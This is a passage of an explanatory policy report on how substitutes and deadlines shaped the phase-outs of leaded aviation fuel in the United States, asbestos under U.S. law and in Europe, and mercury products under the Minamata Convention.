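Many drivers also believed that older cars needed leaded fuel. A few older engines do need a little lead, but people exaggerated the need. Åsa Löfgren and Henrik Hammar (1999) found that some Europeans kept buying leaded gasoline although unleaded was cheaper and the available evidence showed almost no difference in maintenance costs. They attribute these purchases to a lack of reliable information. In Africa, UNEP's team trained pump attendants to reassure customers. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) also credits technical advice and investment in refineries, and reports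 that 86 countries received support.

In 2010 Innospec, formerly called Octel and the remaining producer of lead additives, pleaded guilty in a British court to bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying its product. De Jong thinks the company wanted refineries to hold large stocks to give them a reason to encourage demand. The case proves that corruption occurred in Indonesia, but not how much it delayed the phase-out there or elsewhere.

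By January 2015 only Algeria, Yemen and Iraq still sold leaded gasoline, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. All three produce oil and have their own refineries. In June 2021 Algeria's government announced the end of leaded gasoline. Sonatrach, the state oil company, planned to keep selling it until December, but Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reports that its stocks ran out by July.

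## Lead in aviation fuel

Thirty years after the United States banned leaded gasoline in road vehicles, nearly all of the country's small piston-engine aircraft still use leaded fuel. Their fuel, 100LL (100 octane, low lead), contains tetraethyl lead, the same additive refiners removed from car gasoline. According to the National Academies' *Options for Reducing Lead Emissions from Piston-Engine Aircraft* (2021), a study Congress commissioned, these aircraft became the country's main source of lead emissions once cars stopped using leaded gasoline. The harm is the same as it was with cars, but no unleaded fuel has yet been generally accepted as a replacement for 100LL.

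### Why some aircraft need 100-octane fuel

An aircraft engine must be light for the power it produces. Its power is proportional to its speed, the total volume of its cylinders and the average pressure in them, so designers get more power from a small engine by raising the pressure. They do this by compressing the fuel and air more or by forcing in extra air with a turbocharger. Higher pressure makes knock more likely, and knock can make an engine fail in flight. The National Academies cite research showing that lead may provide up to three octane points of knock protection beyond the fuel's octane rating, so an unleaded fuel rated at exactly 100 may not be enough for some engines.

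Many aircraft don't need 100-octane fuel. In 2011 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that 57% of the piston fleet could use 94-octane fuel and the other 43% needed 100. Swift Fuels, which sells a 94-octane unleaded fuel, puts the share that could use 94 at 68%. But the aircraft that need 100 octane fly the most. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) estimated in 2010 that they burn up to 70% of the fuel. If that is still true, switching every other aircraft to unleaded would cut lead emissions by only about 30%.

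Airports once sold several grades of aviation gasoline. As airlines and air forces switched to jets, demand fell too low to support them all, and by 1972 suppliers had settled on 100LL because every piston aircraft could use it. Most airports now have one tank for aviation gasoline, and a second storage and pumping system costs more than $100,000. Most filling stations had several tanks, so they could sell leaded and unleaded car gasoline side by side. They also had a far larger market. In 2019 Americans used about twice as much car gasoline in a day as aviation gasoline in a year, according to the National Academies.

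Replacing old cars removed most of the lead from American roads, but replacing old aircraft would be far too slow. The average piston aircraft is about 50 years old, and fewer than 1,000 new ones join a fleet of some 170,000 each year. At that rate, replacing the whole fleet would take about 170 years.

### Certification and liability

An aircraft owner may use only the fuels that the FAA has approved for that aircraft type. A fuel company can get a new fuel approved through a supplemental type certificate (STC), which permits a change to an approved design. A 2018 law also lets the FAA test a fuel itself and authorize it for much of the fleet at once. Either way, a mechanic must usually update each aircraft's fuel tank label, flight manual and logbook. Some aircraft may also need new pistons or different ignition timing.

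The age of the fleet makes testing harder. More than 2,600 manufacturers built these aircraft. Many have since closed and left no record of the materials they used, so engineers often can't look up whether a new fuel will damage an old seal.

An STC also doesn't cover the trucks, hoses and tanks that carry the fuel to the aircraft. Distributors and airports therefore want a fuel to have a standard from ASTM International, a body in which refiners, engine makers and other specialists review the technical data. Liability also makes them cautious, because a seller who switches early could lose far more than it stands to gain. FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) notes that most fuel sellers' insurance covers the cost of the fuel but not the consequences of an accident.

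### Four unleaded fuels

In 1990 Congress voted to ban lead in road fuel. The FAA expected that aircraft might be next, so in the mid-1990s it began a more concerted search for an unleaded aviation fuel. Researchers screened more than 250 blends and tested nearly 50 of the best in full-size engines. Every type of additive had drawbacks. Aromatic amines raised octane but damaged seals and some paints, ethers reduced an aircraft's range and could pollute groundwater, and manganese compounds fouled spark plugs. In a later FAA program, six companies proposed 17 fuels, and two reached the final stage of testing. Swift withdrew its fuel from the program in 2018, and Shell's fuel failed engine tests in 2019.

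Four unleaded fuels are now on sale or in advanced testing.

| Fuel and developer | Octane | Approval in mid-2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL94 (Swift Fuels) | 94 | Approved for many lower-powered aircraft; has an ASTM standard | Octane too low for high-compression engines |
| G100UL (GAMI) | 100 | STCs cover all spark-ignition piston engines and nearly all airplanes; helicopters pending | No ASTM standard; reports of damage to paint and seals |
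| 100R (Swift Fuels) | 100 | STCs cover some engines and airplanes; has an ASTM standard; also seeking fleet authorization | Few high-performance aircraft can use it yet |
| UL100 (LyondellBasell and VP Racing) | 100 | Seeking fleet authorization, expected in spring 2027 | Testing unfinished |

G100UL has the broadest approval and the most reported problems. In June 2024 the aircraft maker Cirrus warned that the fuel could degrade the sealant in fuel tanks. That December a California mechanic reported that it had damaged paint and made rubber O-rings swell. GAMI recommends replacing these rings with ones made of other materials. The FAA has not established a cause, because a tank's construction and condition may matter as well as the fuel. In 2023 the University of North Dakota also reported unusual valve wear in engines using UL94, and the engine maker Lycoming found that the fuel may contribute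 to the wear under certain conditions.

Approval for 100R is spreading quickly. In July 2026 the FAA added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes to its approval list (Walsh 2026, *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas*). European and British regulators have since validated American approvals, according to Aviation Week's *Swift 100R Unleaded Avgas Approvals Grow In Europe*. But the FAA notes that the American approvals cover aircraft that could already use UL94. The fuel therefore does not yet replace leaded fuel in the aircraft that burn most of the lead.

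About 3,200 American airports sold 100LL in mid-2026. Only 212 sold any unleaded aviation gasoline, and four sold G100UL. One of the four sellers, in Tupelo, Mississippi, planned to charge $6.99 a gallon, 45 cents more than for full-service 100LL, according to AVweb's *Mississippi FBO Plans G100UL Sales*. Nobody knows what any of the 100-octane unleaded fuels would cost in full production.

Airports also have to consider what other airports will sell. All three developers of 100-octane unleaded fuel support or plan to support mixing their fuel with 100LL in an aircraft's tank, but none supports mixing it with a rival's unleaded fuel. If airports choose different fuels, a pilot could land with a half-full tank at an airport that sells no fuel safe to mix with what is left.

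### The duty to keep selling leaded fuel

In 2024 Congress passed a law that protects the sale of 100LL. If an airport takes federal grants and had 100LL available at any time in 2022, its owner may not restrict or prohibit sales of the fuel. This restriction ends on December 31, 2030, or earlier if someone at the airport sells an unleaded fuel that the FAA has authorized for nearly all piston aircraft and that meets an industry standard or another standard the FAA accepts. An airport that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $5,000 a day.

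This applies a substitution test to each airport separately. It protects pilots who might otherwise land at an airport with no fuel they can use, but it also makes it hard for an airport with one tank to switch to UL94.

The same law directed the FAA to help eliminate leaded aviation gasoline by the end of 2030 and to write a transition plan for doing so "to the extent practicable." It did not ban the fuel, so selling 100LL will remain legal under federal law after the duty to keep selling it expires, unless the FAA issues a separate rule.

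In 2023, the EPA determined that lead from aircraft engines contributes to air pollution that endangers public health. This finding requires the EPA to set emission limits for engines and the FAA to set standards for fuel, but the law gives the FAA no deadline.

Alaska has more time because many of its communities depend on small aircraft and typically receive fuel in bulk once a year. Congress barred both agencies from restricting 100LL there until the end of 2032, or six months after the FAA finds that a suitable unleaded fuel is widely on sale in the state.

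California has banned the sale of leaded aviation fuel from January 1, 2031, the day after the federal duty expires. Colorado gives tax credits to owners who get their aircraft certified for unleaded fuel, and grants to airports. Boulder's airport has started selling UL94 ahead of the state's 2030 phase-out timeline (Ryan, 2026, *Boulder Adds UL94 Under Transition Plan*). In the European Union, companies have needed an authorization to use tetraethyl lead since May 2025, and applicants must assess whether alternatives exist.

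### What FAA has left undecided

FAA published its transition plan in July 2026. It has four phases.

| Phase | Main work | Expected end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish approving the fuels, compare them and test whether they can be mixed | Spring 2027 |
| 2 | Sell unleaded fuel more widely and begin writing the federal rule | Mid-to-late 2028 |
| 3 | Replace 100LL outside Alaska | End of 2030 |
| 4 | Replace 100LL in Alaska | End of 2032 |

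The FAA has put off detailed schedules for the last two phases until it updates the plan, tentatively in late 2027. It doesn't yet know which aircraft will need modifications, what these will cost or who will pay. It is leaving the choice of fuel to the market. Ryan (2026), in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*, points out that the FAA also hasn't defined when unleaded fuel will count as "available," whether by production capacity, number of airports or geographic coverage.

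The 2030 date for the transition to unleaded fuel is uncertain. AOPA reported that the FAA's outgoing deputy administrator, Chris Rocheleau, had suggested the transition could take longer. In its *Comments to FAA on Unleaded Aviation Gasoline*, the environmental law group Earthjustice objected that the draft plan allowed more time than necessary and asked the FAA to treat Alaska's 2032 date as absolute.

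Tetraethyl lead might become unavailable in the United States before any rule takes effect, because the country's only supplier has indicated that it will eventually stop making it.

### Leaded and unleaded fuel side by side in San Diego

Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport in San Diego began selling unleaded UL94 in November 2024. The city bought a towable tank for it so the airport could keep selling leaded 100LL (City of San Diego, 2024). Walsh (2026), in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*, reports that the newsroom inewsource examined two years of sales and found that the airport had sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel and just over 24 gallons of UL94.

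The gap is too large to be explained by the aircraft that can't use UL94. Aircraft that can use it may burn 30% of the fuel nationally. If the same share holds in San Diego, they used about 300,000 gallons there over the two years. Even if UL94 was on sale for only half that time, its potential market was about 150,000 gallons.

Owners also needed a certificate to use UL94. A reader commenting on Walsh's article said the seller had priced it "not to sell," and sales at Long Beach, also in California, suggest that price does matter. A subsidy there was meant to remove the price difference between UL94 and leaded fuel, according to the City of Long Beach's *Unleaded Aviation Fuel Subsidy Program to Launch at Long Beach Airport* (2024). By March 2025 pilots had bought just over 3,000 gallons under the program (*Long Beach Airport Subsidizes More Than 3,000 Gallons of Unleaded Aviation Fuel*,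 2025). That is over a hundred times San Diego's total, but still very little. Most pilots apparently saw no reason to bother changing fuels while 100LL was on sale.

### Chemistry or the lack of a deadline

The simplest explanation for the lack of a ban is that chemists couldn't replace lead. In 2021 the National Academies concluded that decades of research had found no alternative that worked safely in every aircraft, and that tens of thousands of aircraft could not fly safely without leaded fuel. The many failed blends support this explanation, as does Shell's failure, since Shell could have sold a working replacement.

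FAA has also determined that a drop-in replacement for 100LL isn't feasible, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. FAA's definition requires a drop-in fuel to meet the existing specification for 100LL, which includes a minimum amount of lead, so no unleaded fuel can qualify, however well it works.

*The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2* (Papaefstathiou, 2026) argues that the real obstacle to unleaded aviation fuel is a series of choices by institutions. Papaefstathiou, an aircraft owner, points to an unleaded fuel that Lycoming listed as acceptable in 1995 and that most of the fleet could have used, but that nobody sold in the United States. By this account, G100UL won approval for the whole piston fleet in 2022, yet only four airports sell it four years later. *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 1* (Papaefstathiou, 2026) reports that owners of small Rotax engines in South Africa, Australia and most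 of Europe normally use unleaded car fuel, while almost no American airport sells a version they can use.

Papaefstathiou is a frustrated customer, but the FAA partly agrees. It acknowledges that without a mandate, owners may see little reason to modify their aircraft for a fuel they might not find, and airports may see little reason to stock one without an established market.

A leaded fuel called 100VLL, for "very low lead," is the best evidence that chemistry isn't the only obstacle. It has the same octane rating as 100LL, but its maximum lead content is about 20% lower. The FAA declared it acceptable in 2011 for every aircraft that uses 100LL, and airports could put it in their existing tanks. But no refiner sells it, and the National Academies suggest that refiners have no strong incentive to pay for the costlier ingredients.

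Switching from 100LL to 100VLL would require no change to any aircraft, but it might not reduce lead emissions much. The National Academies' estimate of a 20% cut assumes that average lead content would fall by the same percentage as the maximum allowed. The average in 100LL is already well below its limit, so if refiners stayed just under the 100VLL limit, the cut would be only about 4%.

Chemistry better explains the delay in replacing leaded fuel for aircraft that need 100 octane, at least until 2022. An early ban would have grounded many of them, and a deadline might not have produced a fuel in time. When governments cut CFCs in 1987, producers had promising molecules to develop, but developers of aviation fuel kept finding serious flaws in their candidates. The lack of a binding deadline better explains the delay for the rest of the fleet and, increasingly since 2022, for all of it.

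Without banning leaded fuel outright or waiting for a perfect replacement, Congress could have required 100VLL first and then UL94 where airports had room for a second tank, exempting high-compression engines. The National Academies estimate that the two fuels together could cut lead by more than 40% if every eligible aircraft used UL94. Congress instead required airports to keep 100LL available, which assured its producers of a market until as late as the end of 2030.

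## Asbestos: laws that require proof that substitutes are safer

The law that keeps leaded aviation fuel on sale contains a substitution test, a requirement to weigh substitutes before restricting something. A stricter test helped defeat the American asbestos ban in 1991. The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer and that many of the banned products had replacements, but wanted evidence that the replacements were safer.

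Asbestos is a group of natural mineral fibers that resist fire and most solvents. Manufacturers put it in insulation, cement pipes, roofing and brake linings. People who breathe in the fibers can develop lung cancer, lung scarring or mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen), usually decades later. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) cites an estimate that exposure at work kills more than 40,000 Americans a year. Most of the asbestos ever used is chrysotile, or white asbestos.

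### What EPA had to show

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA restrict a chemical already on the market if it posed an "unreasonable risk." The law listed measures from warning labels to a total ban, and required EPA to use the "least burdensome" one that gave adequate protection. EPA also had to consider the chemical's benefits and the availability of substitutes. If companies sued, judges had to strike down any rule that lacked "substantial evidence."

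EPA began work on asbestos in 1979 and issued its ban ten years later. It scheduled the ban in three stages from 1990 to 1996, based partly on when it expected adequate substitutes to be available. EPA exempted a few uses that had no adequate substitute, such as rocket engines, and companies could apply for a waiver if a substitute wasn't ready in time. EPA estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives by 2000, depending on the method of calculation, at a cost of $450–800 million.

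Asbestos companies challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and won. Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

### Milder options and missing substitutes

EPA had compared a total ban with no new regulation. The five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. Smith held that EPA should have started with the mildest measure on the list and calculated the costs and benefits of each in turn. EPA argued that only a ban was adequate because no level of exposure was free of risk, but the court said Congress had not asked for zero risk.

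Read literally, the opinion required EPA to show that no other rule would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Nakayama (1992) defends the ruling in the case note *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* but warns that this reading would make the law ineffective, because a company could always propose a slightly narrower rule.

EPA had also banned some products that had no substitute, arguing that the ban itself would lead companies to invent one. The court partly accepted this ban-first account, agreeing that a ban "can lead to great innovation," but it held that EPA needed a stronger case for banning products without substitutes. The waivers did not solve the problem, since a company would have to persuade EPA that it deserved one.

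### Brakes and pipes

Where substitutes did exist, EPA had declined to assess the harm they might do. It argued that regulators should not have to measure the risks of every replacement before acting on a substance known to kill. The court held that without such an assessment, EPA could not know whether its ban would make workers safer.

Brakes and similar products were the strongest part of EPA's case, accounting for about 102 of the 148 lives it expected the ban to save. The court's main objection was that cars with asbestos-free brakes might stop less well and cause more road deaths. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *TSCA Reform Debate Is Not about Public Safety* treats this possibility as reason enough to reject the ban. Rothschild calls the claim dubious and points out that European cars already used asbestos-free brakes. That is good evidence that engineers could design a safe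 car without asbestos, but weaker evidence that substitutes would be safe in older American cars designed for asbestos linings, where the companies expected trouble.

The court had a better argument about pipes. The likely replacements for asbestos-cement pipe were ductile iron and the plastic PVC, which is made from vinyl chloride, a known human carcinogen. In a part of the opinion that the pipe maker CertainTeed (1991) sent its staff, the court noted that EPA had admitted that making either replacement might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos pipe. In a separate proceeding, EPA had estimated that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year, while the ban on asbestos pipe would save three or four lives in total.

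That comparison exaggerates the danger of switching, because the 20 deaths came from PVC plants in general, not from the extra pipe that would replace asbestos. The court also noted that strict controls might reduce the 20 deaths to one. But EPA had the data to make a fair comparison and had not done so.

### The cost of each life saved

For several products, EPA's own figures made the ban look extremely expensive.

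| Product | Lives saved by 2000 | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Roof coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper | 0.6 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

The court remarked in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over the same 13 years, about twice as many people as the bans on pipe, shingles and coatings would save. Nakayama argues that the comparison is sensible because money spent on banning asbestos shingles could save far more people elsewhere. Some air-pollution rules, for example, saved a life for about $1 million.

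The table covers the products least favorable to the ban. For the ban as a whole, EPA's figures imply a cost of roughly $2–5 million per life saved. These figures leave out most of the benefit, because EPA counted lives saved only through 2000 and asbestos cancers take decades to develop. The court also criticized this short period, and said EPA could not use the uncounted lives as a "trump card" to justify any cost, however high.

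### What remained of the ban

In November 1991 the court clarified that EPA could still ban products that nobody was making, importing or processing in the United States on July 12, 1989, when EPA published the rule (Environmental Law Reporter's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* summarizes the order). These turned out to be flooring felt and a few kinds of paper. The ban on new uses of asbestos also survived, so the court upheld the ban only where no current user had to switch.

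Environmentalists blamed the law. After the ruling, NRDC called the burden on EPA "insurmountable", and EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same provision until Congress changed it. Rothschild, who studied EPA's archives, blames the agency instead. EPA had refused to put a monetary value on the lives saved and had left most of the general public out of its count. Rothschild calculates that including these deaths would have put the benefits of EPA's 1984 draft at about $7.5 billion, against costs of $5.8 billion.

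That result depends on how heavily one discounts future benefits. At the 10% rate the White House budget office wanted, the costs exceed the benefits. For the final 1989 rule, valuing the 202 lives gives about $330 million in benefits against $450 million in costs, so EPA would still have needed to count more deaths to show a net benefit. Better accounting would probably have made the ban much easier to defend, but EPA would still have lacked the comparison with substitutes.

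American companies gave up most asbestos anyway. According to the US Geological Survey, consumption fell from 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than 1,000 tonnes a year by the mid-2010s. Lawsuits by sick workers probably contributed more to this decline than regulation did. Workers who sued had to prove that asbestos had caused harm, but not that a substitute such as PVC pipe was safer.

### The 2016 amendment

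Congress rewrote the test in 2016 and deleted the words "least burdensome." EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering "costs or other nonrisk factors." If it does, EPA must regulate the chemical until the risk is no longer unreasonable.

EPA must still consider substitutes, but at a later step. Before banning a use, it must consider, as far as practicable, whether feasible alternatives that are better for health or the environment will be reasonably available when the ban takes effect. This means a substitute need not be ready when EPA writes the rule. EPA may also grant a temporary exemption if a critical use has no feasible safer alternative, if a ban would seriously disrupt the economy or national security, or if the chemical is substantially safer than the alternatives.

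EPA used the new law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile in March 2024, mainly gaskets and the diaphragms that some plants use to separate chemicals when making chlorine from salt water. The Environmental Defense Fund (2022) had argued that neither use qualified for an exemption. EPA did not exempt chlorine makers, but it gave them much more time to comply than the two years it had first proposed.

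| Use of chrysotile | Deadline, counted from May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Importing diaphragms for chlorine plants | Immediate |
| Replacement vehicle brakes, oilfield brake blocks and some gaskets | 6 months |
| Sheet gaskets in most chemical plants | 2 years |
| Sheet gaskets for making titanium dioxide or processing nuclear material | 5 years, or until the end of 2037 at one federal nuclear site |
| Using diaphragms in chlorine plants | 5 years, but 8 for a company's second plant and 12 for its third if it switches to membranes |

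A long deadline works much like an exemption, except that the user knows when it will end. EPA also had to consider the risks of substitutes again. It acknowledged that the replacement diaphragms and membranes contain more PFAS, a group of very persistent chemicals, some of them toxic. The amended law allowed it to weigh this and still proceed with the ban.

### The 2024 rule in court

In June 2025, under a new administration, EPA said it would reconsider the ban. It dropped the idea a month later. Chemical industry associations had sued to weaken the rule, while a union and several health groups had sued to strengthen it. The cases went to the Fifth Circuit, the court that had rejected the 1989 ban.

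On November 19, 2026, the court dismissed all the challenges. Judge Kurt Engelhardt wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) that no party had properly shown that the rule harmed it or its members, so the court had no power to decide whether the rule was lawful. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that Olin, a chlorine maker the rule regulated directly, had withdrawn its own challenge in May. The ban remains in force, though the losing parties can still ask for a rehearing or Supreme Court review. The ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

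The asbestos ban survived because its opponents failed to prove they had a right to sue, so it is weak evidence that the new test makes bans easier to defend. Two months before the asbestos decision, another panel of the same court had struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, which EPA had also issued under the law as amended in 2016. That rule banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). Engelhardt expressly declined to discuss what the methylene chloride decision means for later cases.

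### How Europe compared the substitutes

In 1998 British experts made the kind of comparison EPA had declined to make. They examined the three main substitutes for chrysotile in cement and brakes: para-aramid (a strong synthetic fiber), polyvinyl alcohol and cellulose. Paul Harrison and colleagues published their reasoning in *Environmental Health Perspectives* in 1999.

Nobody had decades of health records for workers exposed to para-aramid or polyvinyl alcohol fibers, so the experts reasoned from how asbestos causes disease. A dangerous fiber must get into the air, and it must be thin enough to reach the deep lung, long enough that the body's cells can't easily remove it, and durable enough to stay there. Chrysotile splits lengthwise into ever finer fibers, whereas most of the synthetic fibers are too thick to reach the deep lung. Cellulose is durable, but people had worked with it for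 a long time without similar disease. The experts did not claim that the three substitutes were harmless, but they concluded that chrysotile was more hazardous than any of them and that its continued use in these products was unjustifiable.

The European Union's scientific committee reached a similar conclusion that year. In 1999 the EU adopted a ban on chrysotile that took effect in 2005, with an exception for diaphragms in existing chlorine plants. That exception ended in 2025.

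France had already banned asbestos from 1997, and Canada, a major exporter, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Trade rules allow a country to restrict imports if this is "necessary" to protect health, which depends partly on whether a less restrictive policy is reasonably available. Canada proposed "controlled use," meaning rules for handling asbestos safely.

In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for France. It held that each country may choose its own level of protection, and France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease. It found that controlled use was not a real alternative because it would still leave some people at risk, such as builders and people repairing their own homes. Canada also objected that the substitutes might be dangerous. The Appellate Body answered that a government may legitimately stop a highly risky product while allowing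 a less risky one, and need not quantify the risk.

The Fifth Circuit had rejected almost the same argument from EPA. The main difference was who decided how much risk was acceptable. The WTO left that choice to France, while the Fifth Circuit held that Congress had already ruled out a zero-risk goal.

### When the user has to prove that no alternative exists

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, can place the burden of proof on companies that want to use a hazardous chemical. REACH restricts asbestos, and for a restriction, officials must show an unacceptable risk and consider alternatives. But companies can't use certain chemicals of very high concern after a set date without an authorization. A company that can't show that it adequately controls the risk must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. A suitable alternative must reduce the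 overall risk and be technically and economically feasible.

In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled an authorization for lead chromate pigments, used in some paints. Sweden had argued that safer pigments were already on sale. The court held that an applicant has failed to prove its case if doubt remains about whether alternatives exist. The EU's highest court upheld the result in 2021. The European Commission has granted most applications, however, so the burden is less severe than the rule suggests.

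| Test | Who must prove what | If the evidence on alternatives is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| US law as the court read it in 1991 | EPA: milder rules would fail and the ban would not do more harm than good | The hazard stays |
| US law since 2016 | EPA: the risk is unreasonable; it must consider alternatives as far as practicable | EPA may still impose a ban |
| REACH authorization based on benefits to society | The user: benefits outweigh risks and no suitable alternative exists | The user must stop |

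### Did the bans damage economies?

Governments considering an asbestos ban often worry about its cost. In a 2018 article in the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health*, Lucy Allen and colleagues compared national economic output before and after countries banned asbestos or reduced their use of it, and reported no observable lasting fall.

This is reassuring about national economies, but asbestos is such a small part of any economy that even a painful ban might not show up in national totals. Countries also tend to ban asbestos once they use little of it. A ban could still badly hurt a town that depends on mining it.

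### Who should bear the burden of proof?

The best argument for the 1991 ruling is that bans can cause regrettable substitution, as happened with the solvent 1-bromopropane. A regulator that refuses to look at the replacements cannot prevent this. Requiring the comparison also gives the work to an agency with scientists, instead of leaving it to workers who may find out that a substitute is harmful by becoming ill.

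The argument against the ruling is that it treats ignorance about a substitute as a reason to keep a product known to be deadly. Asbestos had been in use so long that researchers could count its victims, and no new material can have a comparable record. The manufacturer of the old product can therefore always call for more research on substitutes. Rothschild complains that the Fifth Circuit allowed roughly this when it accepted the asbestos industry's word that credible studies linked substitutes to cancer.

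Suppose, for example, that a product kills 100 people a year, and its substitute will probably kill 5 but might kill 200. Switching saves lives on average unless the chance of 200 deaths exceeds about 49%. If that chance is 10%, the expected toll after switching is about 25 a year, so delaying the switch for five years of further study would lead to about 375 additional deaths. The study might still be worthwhile, but the ban shouldn't wait for it.

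By this reasoning, EPA had a strong case on brake fibers, although it still had to consider stopping distances. Its case on pipes was much weaker, because its own figures suggested that the replacements might be about as dangerous. The British review also suggests that regulators could sometimes do something between acting blindly and waiting decades. Its experts compared the substitutes using what scientists already knew about fibers, and were confident enough to recommend replacing chrysotile. EPA would have had less evidence about some of these materials in 1989, but a similar comparison would have answered one of the court's main objections.

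## Mercury: a treaty that sets a date for each product

The Minamata Convention, a treaty that governments adopted in 2013, covers dozens of uses of mercury and sets separate rules for most of them. Some of these uses had cheap substitutes in 2013, some had expensive ones, and a few arguably had none. The treaty is therefore a good case for studying whether the strictness of a rule is related to the availability and cost of substitutes.

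Mercury damages the brain and nerves, particularly before birth. The Minamata Convention is named after the Japanese city where a chemical factory's mercury waste poisoned people who ate local fish. The treaty took effect in 2017 and has 153 members.

### Dates, extensions and exclusions

The treaty lists products in Annex A, most of them with a phase-out date. After that date, members must ban the product's manufacture, import and export, but people can keep using what they already own. Annex B sets phase-out dates for industrial processes, though a few have conditions instead. A separate article covers small-scale gold mining.

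A member that can't meet a date can register for a five-year exemption and then ask the other members for five more years. Bangladesh, India and Thailand received such extensions in November 2025. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), part of a series on UN environmental talks, several delegates doubted that the requests met the treaty's requirements. Members can also opt out of a newly added ban within a year of being notified.

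The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2026) lists products that Annex A doesn't cover, including products essential for military use, products for traditional or religious practices, and vaccines that contain a mercury preservative. The annex also excludes switches, measuring devices and lamps for electronic displays, but only where no feasible mercury-free alternative exists. The military, religious and vaccine exclusions apply even if a substitute exists.

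| Use | State of the substitute when governments set the rule | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Mercury-free versions on sale, even for hearing aids | Ban after 2020; low-mercury button cells after 2025 |
| Thermometers | Accurate and affordable in most countries | Ban after 2020, except some high-precision or built-in devices |
| Fluorescent lamps | LEDs expensive in 2013, but cheaper to run and widely sold by 2022 | Lamps with the most mercury banned after 2020; the rest of those for general lighting after 2025, 2026 or 2027 |
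| Dental amalgam | Mercury-free fillings in routine use, but costlier for some health systems | Phase-down from 2013; ban after 2034 unless a dentist considers amalgam necessary |
| Cosmetics | Other preservatives available, except for some eye products | Ban after 2020 above one part per million, and after 2025 at any level, except those eye products |
| Chlor-alkali plants, which make chlorine | Mercury-free methods in use for decades | Ban after 2025 |
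| Vinyl chloride production | Mercury-free catalysts for existing plants unproven in 2013 | Ban five years after members find such catalysts feasible |
| Small-scale gold mining | Mercury-free methods known, but they require equipment and money | Reduce use, and eliminate it where feasible; no date |

### Why the dates match the substitutes

The negotiators planned for uses with finished substitutes to get early dates, which is why the table seems to support the substitute-first account. In November 2007, before formal negotiations began, governments asked for an analysis of the main mercury products and processes that had effective substitutes, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–16 November 2007* (2007). The result was UNEP's *Report on the major mercury-containing products and processes*.

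More evidence came during the talks. In *Economics of Conversion to Mercury Free Products*, a study for UNEP, Morose and Lindberg (2011) found that two American manufacturers' mercury-free hearing-aid batteries, thermometer batteries and most of their mercury-free blood-pressure devices worked as well as the mercury versions. From 2008, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the campaign group Health Care Without Harm ran a project to show that hospitals could do without mercury thermometers.

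The match between the phase-out dates and the readiness of substitutes does not show which caused which. In an introduction to the treaty's text, the United Nations says the negotiations and the expectation of phase-out dates "catalyzed" the switch to mercury-free technologies. The UN has an interest in praising its own treaty, but the claim is plausible, because DuPont also resumed its research on CFC substitutes when it expected regulation. If manufacturers prepared for the dates in advance, the ban could be the reason a substitute was ready on time.

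Several of the bans also required almost no sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of whether governments would give up something valuable. In 2022 Canada and Switzerland proposed banning mercury in photographic film and in satellite propellant. Canada acknowledged that few people used these products and said listing them could prevent their return.

The mismatches are more informative. The European Union banned mercury in all button cells from October 2015, according to the Zero Mercury Working Group, a coalition of environmental groups, but the treaty allowed low-mercury ones for another ten years. The Zero Mercury Working Group (2022) also noted that the treaty's expert group had found no evidence that an exception for certain high-precision switches was still necessary. Members set an end date for those switches in 2023, but India secured a continued exception for research and development.

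Having a substitute ready and a deadline set does not guarantee that countries will switch. By about 2022, 33 of the 113 governments that had reported on their progress had not yet taken measures to implement the 2020 product bans. Health Care Without Harm's *Switching to alternatives* describes hospitals on every continent replacing mercury thermometers and blood-pressure devices, often saving money. Yet countries still needed help to make the switch, and Eco-Business' *US$134-million initiative aims to eliminate mercury-containing medical devices* describes a UNEP-led project to provide it. UNEP (2019) also warned of a small flaw in the digital replacements, whose button cells might contain mercury.

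### How fluorescent lamps got an end date

A fluorescent lamp needs mercury to produce light, so manufacturers can reduce the amount but not eliminate it. In 2013 negotiators banned only the lamps with the most mercury, such as small compact fluorescents with more than 5 milligrams. Many governments were then promoting compact fluorescents as an efficient replacement for incandescent bulbs, and LEDs were still expensive.

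At the March 2022 conference, African countries proposed banning most fluorescent lighting. Members agreed to end the most common household type, compact lamps of up to 30 watts with built-in control gear, after 2025. They also nearly set dates for several types of the long tubes common in offices. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21–25 March 2022* (2022) reports that India dropped its objections on the last day, but Iran insisted on leaving the dates to the next conference.

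Some industry associations and governments had argued that certain tubes had no "plug and play" LED replacement, according to *What Happened at Mercury Treaty COP 4.2* by IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals. The objection was about drop-in substitutes, since an LED that needs new wiring or a new fixture can still light an office.

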